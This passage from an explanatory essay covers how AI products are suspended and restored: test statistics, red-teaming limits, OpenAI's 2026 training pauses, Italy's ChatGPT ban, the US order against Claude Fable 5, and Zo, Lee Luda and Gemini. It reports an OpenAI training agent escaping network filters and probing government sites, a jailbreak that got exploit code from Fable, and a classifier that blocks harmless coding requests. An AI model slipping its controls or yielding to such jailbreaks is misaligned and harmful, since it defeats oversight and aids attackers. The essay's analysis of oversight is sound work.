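| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 96 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 288,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 |

Three thousand clean trials are still consistent with up to 96 abusive posts a day. Keeping the expected number below one takes about 288,000 clean trials. Even then, a clean day isn't guaranteed, because when the expected number is exactly one, the chance of at least one abusive post is 63%.

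At the rate it replied at launch, Tay could have produced 288,000 replies in two days, but one person reading them at ten seconds each would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Software can read them faster, but if it recognises only 80% of abusive replies, the developer needs to test 360,000 replies to reach the same conclusion.

A developer can also pass by repeating the test enough times. A system that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed run and tests again, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is about 64%. A condition of this kind therefore needs to include a promise by the developer to publish the failed runs too.

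### When attackers choose the inputs

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test messages resemble the ones the public will send. This assumption is roughly true for most software, but it was badly wrong for Tay.

Suppose, to use an invented number, that one ordinary message in a million says "repeat after me" followed by something vile. A test with 288,000 ordinary messages has a 75% chance of including none. If it includes none, Tay would pass, and the result would be accurate for ordinary users. But attackers don't choose messages at random. Once the command is on 4chan, a crowd of people sends the one message that always works. The trials also stop being independent, because people who see a success learn what to type.

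Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, helps with this, while more random testing does little. Red-teaming cannot give a failure rate for the public, because the testers' messages are no more typical than the trolls' were. If the testers succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they have shown only that people with their skills, time and access could not find one. "Twenty people tried for two weeks and found no weakness" is therefore a much more informative result than "Tay passed red-teaming".

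The effort needed to break the system is also worth measuring. If testers could break the old Tay in ten minutes but need 40 hours to break the repaired one, the repair has helped, because most of Tay's abusers were passing the time and would have given up. The improvement is smaller than it looks from those figures, though, because one stubborn person can spend the 40 hours and post the method for everyone else.

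Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many ways to make Tay abusive remain unfound, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 ways and the other finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so its 15 may be about half of the total, which would then be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which would leave about five. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

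### OpenAI's staged return to training in 2026

OpenAI's resumption of its internal work after July 2026 is a recent example of a return in stages, though it involved research systems, not a public product. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products continued throughout, so OpenAI had no users to reassure and could take its time more easily than a company with a suspended chatbot.

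Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored more limited code execution. It then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some resumed under new controls and others needed further changes. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and did not bring it back during this period, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*.

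On 18 August, the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold, waiting for evidence from smaller runs. So was a significant share of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that the company thought might be able to attack well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety research into the new, more isolated environments, which makes sense because that research could help show whether the rest of the work was ready. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

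On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go slowly until the model had "the right safeguards", as OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were the right ones. By 26 August some more research was slowly resuming, and the company was writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve its restart. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later the company released it to selected organisations, with paying customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

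Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network filters. OpenAI stopped the run and, within a week, paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement quoted by KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would end this second pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which is almost the wording Lee used about Tay more than ten years earlier. The company's report on the incident, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was more specific. The pause would last until OpenAI had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", and the model involved would not resume training at all.

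The second version is much better because it names a defect. Its red-teaming requirement is weaker than it looks, since a company can do the red-teaming and then resume regardless of the result. OpenAI does seem to have acted on the results. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, BNN Bloomberg reported three weeks later. The report does not mention whether the resumed work included the large run held back in August.

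The second pause counts partly against the first return, because the controls OpenAI described in August included stronger barriers between risky work and the internet. But a staged return is meant to allow for mistakes, and this one let OpenAI stop again before the agent did damage comparable to July's. The company also reported far more than Microsoft had. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of its models' unexpected or worrying behaviour. Throughout, however, OpenAI was the only judge of its own decisions.

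One of the August rules would be useful to any developer. When a monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue.

### A condition Microsoft could have published

Microsoft could have published something like this in April 2016, once it had studied the failure:

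> Tay will return only after the steps below, and we will report our progress by 30 June, even if we have made none. Tay repeated abuse on command and also wrote abusive replies that nobody had dictated, so we will first remove the command, publish the cause of the other replies, and replay the messages that led to them. Two outside teams will then each spend two weeks trying to make Tay abusive. We will fix every method they find and publish the number. Next, Tay will answer people on Twitter for 20 days, at ten replies a minute, and our staff will read each reply before it appears. Tay passes if none of these 288,000 replies praises genocide, demeans people for their race, religion or sex, or sexually insults a named person. Three people from outside Microsoft, whom we cannot dismiss, will see every result, including failed runs, decide whether Tay has passed, and publish their reasons.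 If it has passed, Tay may post on Twitter at the same speed without staff reading its replies first. Photo captions, other services and any other chatbot built on the same technology will need a new decision. Staff on duty will switch Tay off if it publishes two replies within 24 hours that would have failed the test, or if users find any method of producing such replies that others can copy. Only the outside panel can then let it return.

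Two people at a time could read ten replies a minute. The 20 days on Twitter would also expose Tay to real trolls, which no private test could do, while keeping its worst replies from the public. The last clause is there mainly because trolls who knew about the readers might save their best tricks until the readers had gone.

The trigger for switching the bot off has to allow for the failure rate that the test accepts. At ten replies a minute, a Tay that only just met the standard of one abusive post in 96,000 would publish one about every week, so switching it off each time would mean weekly suspensions for a bot performing as promised. Two abusive posts in one day would happen by chance on only about 1% of days. The rule about methods that others can copy makes no such allowance, and it would have applied to "repeat after me" as soon as the instructions appeared on 4chan.

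Tay might well have failed, since few chatbots of 2016 could have given 288,000 clean replies to Twitter users. A company might also reasonably think the standard too strict for a bot that told jokes. Microsoft could then have kept the readers permanently, argued publicly for a looser standard, or announced that it was retiring Tay.

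## When a government decides: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude Fable 5

Microsoft chose to suspend Tay, set the condition for its return and alone judged whether it had met that condition. A government can make these decisions instead, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in spring 2023 and the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In both cases, service returned within about a month. The Italian authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return, but the Commerce Department published nothing similar for Anthropic.

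### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses and part of the credit card details of paying subscribers. The Italian authority, known as the Garante, opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, gives four grounds for the order:

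- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- Some of what ChatGPT said about people was false.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13.

Whether this was an emergency is debatable. Only the leak was new, and it is not one of the four grounds. The other problems had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT four months earlier. The best defence of the Garante's haste is that ChatGPT was gaining users very quickly, so each week of delay would have affected more people.

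OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would defer to the Italian government, "though we think we are following all privacy laws", according to iubenda's *The Italian Garante has blocked ChatGPT*. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and refunded its subscribers there. The block stopped it from collecting new conversations from Italy, but did little for Italians whose data it had already used in training, since ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. Someone in France, for example, could ask it about a person in Milan.

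On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and the two sides talked by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain demands. The table lists the nine demands in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) alongside what OpenAI later told the Garante it had done.

| Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data, including for training | 30 April | Published a privacy policy covering training |
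| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of data about them obtained from others | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests |
| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves, or have it deleted if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Went on researching correction, and took requests by email or the same form |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register, or when they first return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
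| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead, which does not require consent |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Turn away anyone who gives an age under 18 | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
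| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages, and start carrying it out by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods in May, and chose an outside company in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper notices without prior agreement |

OpenAI had to meet only the first seven demands before ChatGPT could return. This was a much better re-release condition than the one Peter Lee wrote for Tay, because the demands were public and had dates, and anyone could check most of them on OpenAI's website.

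The demands required little change to ChatGPT itself, however. The first seven concerned notices, forms, legal grounds and an age check. OpenAI could meet all seven without making ChatGPT's statements about people more accurate, and none dealt with the kind of fault that had leaked users' data. The Garante could fairly answer that it was dealing only with the urgent part of the case, since its inquiry into possible violations continued.

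ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, the same day OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had complied. A spokesman told the news agency ANSA that the company had "met or clarified" the authority's concerns (ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023)). That wording allowed for concerns that had not been fully met, and OpenAI's age check was weaker than the one the Garante had ordered. Publishing conditions lets outsiders see when whoever judges compliance has accepted less than they asked for, but doesn't prevent it.

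The two demands that fell due after the return caused more trouble. The Garante objected strongly to the information campaign because OpenAI had not agreed it in advance, and in June it said the company's revised plans for newspapers and television were below expectations. OpenAI chose a firm called Yoti for age verification. One of its methods estimated age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years, which is large when the aim is to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The Garante had reserved the right to act again if OpenAI fell short, but another ban would have cut off everyone who had just got ChatGPT back. An authority that cares about a demand should probably require the company to meet it before the product returns.

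### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little, had no system for checking ages, and had not run the campaign ordered in April 2023.

A judge in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), was about which country's authority was entitled to decide the case. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company whose data processing affects several member states normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but on 15 February 2024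 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as an EU establishment. The judge held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should then have passed the case to the Irish authority.

The Garante had argued that it could keep jurisdiction over violations that had ended by that date, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Christakis and Monga (2026) reply in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the distinction should decide who can act. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If it cannot, perhaps nobody can. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

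The judgment does not suggest that the 2023 ban was unlawful, since OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time. The judge also noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's authority leads.

The ban led OpenAI to make a set of changes in four weeks, while the fine had produced nothing after three years of proceedings. A regulator that wants results might therefore prefer a ban, even though it also hurts users who have done nothing wrong. In early 2025, the Garante used the same kind of measure against two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

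### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They phrased their prompts in a way that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

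At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a government licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

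The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that even companies with only American staff could lose the service.

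Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked, among other things, what criteria the department would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

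On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let it restore Mythos for a list of approved organisations, while Fable stayed offline. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that talks had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

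The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic had changed two things by then. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It had also made four commitments to the government:

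- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release;
- to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Only the classifier directly addressed the reported flaw in Fable. The commitments mostly concerned future models and jailbreaks. They may well be useful, since earlier testing could prevent another shutdown three days after a launch. But the public cannot tell whether the department lifted the controls because Fable had become safer or because Anthropic had become more cooperative. A government that can keep a product offline can ask for almost anything in return for restoring it, so it should publish its demands, as the Garante did.

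### What a 99% block rate shows

Anthropic reported that its new safeguards blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases might yield information too vague to help an attacker. This is good evidence that the company fixed the reported problem, but little evidence about how the safeguards handle other techniques.

The figure is the probability that the safeguards block a request *given that* the person is using this technique, but attackers can use others. To take invented numbers, suppose the safeguards block nine techniques 99% of the time and a tenth 40% of the time. The average block rate across the ten is about 93%, but anyone who knows the tenth technique will use only that one and succeed in 60% of attempts.

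Training makes the problem worse because engineers taught the classifier to recognise this behaviour, so it is likely to score higher on that than on anything new. It may have learned something general that also stops similar techniques, but the only way to find out is to have people invent new techniques and try them.

An attacker who tries a single technique 100 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, will probably succeed at least once. But Anthropic's other defences can more easily catch someone who sends 100 suspicious requests. The company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days partly to look for such patterns.

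The better evidence about other techniques comes from attempts to find them. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one since. This makes a general failure of the safeguards less likely, but it does not rule out narrower failures like the one Amazon's researchers found after that testing.

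Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's summary is weaker evidence than a published report with methods and numbers would be. If the praise covered the original safeguards too, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the order is harder to explain.

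The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Fable then passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic did not say how often this happens, but even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the Amazon technique and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 harmless requests for every real attempt.

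*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints about coding and basic biology questions. The biology complaints are hard to attribute to a classifier that Anthropic built for a cybersecurity problem.

If the jailbreak could help attackers do serious damage, blocking 100 harmless requests to stop one attempt is justified. But if it gave them nothing new, as Anthropic maintained, the classifier inconveniences programmers for almost no gain in safety. Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unblocks only those and not the dangerous ones.

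### Was the order justified?

The government never published a detailed case for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the fullest public defence at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Other officials defended the order anonymously. One told Politico it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Another said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

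These facts support a reasonable argument for the order. Anthropic had itself treated the underlying model as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and within three days of the launch, the government knew that somebody had bypassed them. Officials could not be sure that evening how much the technique made possible. If it gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities, foreign intelligence services could have used it over the weekend. If Anthropic also refused a voluntary pause, an order was the only way to get one.

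Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its later tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point about weaker models in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

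The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers had shown. It is weaker evidence about what more determined people could do with the technique, because the researchers had still got past the model's safeguards, even if they found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities, and it may well have been right. But someone outside Anthropic needed to check this, and a short pause would have allowed time for it.

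The argument about halting all releases works against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but it is weaker against a rule that an unusually powerful model should go offline for a few days while outsiders assess how serious a jailbreak is. The government announced neither rule, so Anthropic had to guess what standard it had failed. The company later drafted its severity scale partly to supply such a standard.

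The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It barred a British engineer defending a hospital from using Fable but let an American criminal legally keep using it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. The department restricted access by nationality because it was using export law, not because anyone had shown that foreigners were the main threat.

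Critics attacked both sides. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calls the order "simply cartoonish" coming from a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blames Anthropic's publicity, arguing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it. That is a fair point about marketing but a poor reason for an order, because companies will describe fewer of their models' dangers if the government penalises them for doing so.

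Some people doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two other explanations. One is that the order escalated Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. The other is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. There is little public evidence for either explanation, but the government encouraged such theories by giving so few reasons.

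A pause of a few days to test the jailbreak would have been defensible, but it is much harder to defend an unexplained order that kept Fable offline for nearly three weeks with no published criteria for its return.

### What authorities can order now

Neither government used a law written for AI. The Garante relied on its power under the GDPR to limit or ban the processing of personal data. That power works against a chatbot only where there is a privacy problem, so it would have been little use against Tay's insults.

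The EU has since passed its AI Act. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct it or, as appropriate, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations using it or putting it out of use. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a general chatbot is not automatically included.

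This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the Council agreed on changes to the Act in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). On the proposed timetable, providers do not yet have to comply with Article 20.

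Two other powers matter more for systems like ChatGPT and Fable, and both have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is necessary and appropriate. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 79, national authorities that find a risky AI system in breach of the Act can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A new Tay would be a borderline case, because an authority would have to show both that its abuse threatened people's health, safety or fundamental rights and that it broke one of the Act's rules.

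The American power is broader and less certain. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions, one about emerging technologies essential to national security and the other about the risk that foreign military intelligence would use an export. The department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and the use of a model over the internet as an export, and the law firm calls both steps novel.

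The department's authority is harder to establish when people use a model over the internet. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

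Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. That makes them quick to issue, which is useful in an emergency, but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

An executive order of 2 June had called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that the arrangement was voluntary in name only.

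As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not replaced this arrangement with a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

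## What came back: Zo, Luda and Gemini's images of people

ChatGPT returned to Italy with new notices and forms, and Claude Fable 5 returned as the same model with an extra classifier. In both cases the developer clearly brought back what it had switched off. Other developers built something different while their products were offline. Microsoft followed Tay with a chatbot called Zo. The South Korean company Scatter Lab discarded the model behind its chatbot Lee Luda and gave the name to a new one. Google restored its Gemini app's ability to draw people, but used a new model.

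Whether these companies kept their word depends on what they promised to bring back. That could be the same system after repairs, any system that keeps the old name, or a successor that does the same job under another name.

| | Tay and Zo | Lee Luda | Gemini's images of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time offline | Over eight months until Zo's launch; Tay never returned | 21 months | About six months |
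| Stated condition | Confidence that Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent | A period of improvement | Significant improvement and extensive testing |
| Evidence offered | None | 99.56% of sampled replies were safe, against a target of 99% | A list of the kinds of work done, without results |
| Scope of return | One messaging app at first, with whole topics blocked | Scatter Lab's own app | Paying users, in English |
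| Faults or limits afterwards | Offensive remarks, and refusals of harmless ones | Evasive or scripted replies to remarks the software flags | No images of children |

### Zo, the successor

Microsoft released Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* began with "Tay take two?", but Microsoft's spokeswoman called Zo "a new chatbot" and attributed it to the company's "continued learning". Microsoft never said it had met Peter Lee's condition for Tay's return, which would not have applied to Zo if it was a new product.

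Microsoft was vague about what it had learned from Tay. In 2018 a spokesperson said of Zo, Tay's successor, that the company used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation", according to Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*.

Microsoft at first limited Zo to Kik because of what had happened to Tay on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's "Zo" chatbot picked up some offensive habits* (2017). Microsoft also stopped Zo from discussing entire subjects, including Brexit and Black Lives Matter. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo answered that politics was not something to "casually discuss". After Zo had turned down politics four times, the reporter asked what it would like to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle.

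These precautions did not stop every offensive remark. In mid-2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter who had asked about healthcare that the Quran was "very violent". This was the bot's fourth message in the conversation. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. Its stated objection was that they would not encourage people to keep chatting. Microsoft had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so it could have missed this fault even if it had been excellent at anticipating malicious users.

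Zo had much in common with Tay. BuzzFeed News reported that the two shared the same technological backbone, although Microsoft described Zo's version as more evolved and would not give details. Both bots had teenage personas and young users. Microsoft had therefore released a bot similar to Tay without publicly explaining how it had dealt with Tay's faults.

Zo never had a public failure on the scale of Tay's. By 2018 it was available on Twitter, Skype, Facebook Messenger and GroupMe as well as Kik, and Microsoft counted more than 100 million conversations. That record is fairly good evidence that the precautions prevented a public disaster, but weaker evidence that the bot behaved well in private, because an offensive reply in a private chat becomes known only if somebody publishes it. Microsoft retired Zo in stages between March and September 2019.

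### Lee Luda, the old name on a new model

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people used it. On 11 January 2021 the company suspended the bot, which had called lesbians "disgusting" and had answered a question about disabled people with "They inevitably have to die". Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that the company promised to "return as a better Iruda".

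That sounded like a promise to repair the same system, but four days later, on 15 January, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Luda's database and trained models and start from scratch. It had not decided whether to keep the character, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

The company changed course because of where Luda's conversation came from. Scatter Lab had another app, Science of Love, to which people submitted their chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk so that it could estimate how much affection their partners felt. It had used these chats to build Luda. On 28 April 2021 South Korea's privacy commission fined it 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains. The commission found that:

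- Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. (The company had said in January that it removed such details.)
- Luda picked its replies from a store of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written.
- The app's terms mentioned "New Service Development", which was too vague to count as consent to any of this.
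- The company had also published models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, together with 1,431 messages that revealed some people's first names and locations.

Repairing the old Luda would therefore not have been enough. A filter could have stopped it from insulting lesbians, but the bot would still have sent strangers sentences that other people had written in private. When the fault lies in the material used to build a system, the developer may have to build a new one.

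After discarding the old system, Scatter Lab still faced claims from people whose messages it had used. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered it to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's argument that training Luda was scientific research and needed no consent. Scatter Lab has appealed.

Scatter Lab kept the character in the end, and its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, explained why in an interview for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021). Users had written to the company after the suspension, and one said that Luda had remembered a birthday that even the user's parents had not. People like this had lost a companion, and a better chatbot with a different name and personality would not have replaced it. It is less clear whether a new model with the old name did, because the new Luda had learned to talk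 from different data and Scatter Lab had deliberately changed how it replied.

Most of the changes dealt with known causes. Scatter Lab asked Science of Love's users for consent again. It trained the new Luda on data without details of gender or age, to reduce bias, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. The bot now composed its own sentences instead of selecting stored ones, a change that *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* also describes. Composing sentences makes a chatbot much less likely to repeat private messages, but it can still produce insults.

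### How well Scatter Lab tested Luda

Scatter Lab had tested the first Luda too. About 2,000 people tried it over roughly six months, and staff banned the bot from using the violent and prejudiced words that came up. The list of banned words covered only what those testers had provoked, and 820,000 people went on to talk to the bot. Kim told Chea that the list had been insufficient because there are so many ways to tempt an AI into discriminatory remarks.

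Before relaunching, Scatter Lab ran a trial from 4 to 23 October 2022. Unlike Microsoft and Google, it then published a measure of how the new version behaved. In a random sample, 99.56% of Luda's replies were safe, against a target of 99%, according to Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Luda returned on 27 October on the company's own app, Nutty.

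Scatter Lab's target and result are much better than a statement of confidence, but they are hard to interpret. A rate of 99.56% means that about one reply in 227 was unsafe. If unsafe replies occur at random, someone who gets 300 replies from Luda in a day has a 73% chance of seeing at least one. A bot that posted as often as Tay did in its 16 hours would publish about 420 unsafe replies. How bad that is depends on what Scatter Lab counted as unsafe, because a single percentage doesn't distinguish an awkward joke about dieting from a call for somebody's death.

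The announcement, as Seungjin Lee reports it, also omits the sample size. A score of 99.56% could mean two unsafe replies out of 450 or 44 out of 10,000. With the larger sample, the company could be confident that it had beaten its target, but with the smaller one, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, which would miss it.

Most of the other figures in the announcement were about how much people liked the bot. Users talked to it about 40% more each week than to the previous model and took about 85% more screenshots. These figures have little to do with why Luda had been offline, though they are encouraging for a company that sells companionship.

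### Gemini's images of people

Google's promise was easier to keep because it concerned a feature rather than a character. The company paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, when users published results such as a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. In the company's apology, Raghavan promised to improve and test the feature but gave no date for its return.

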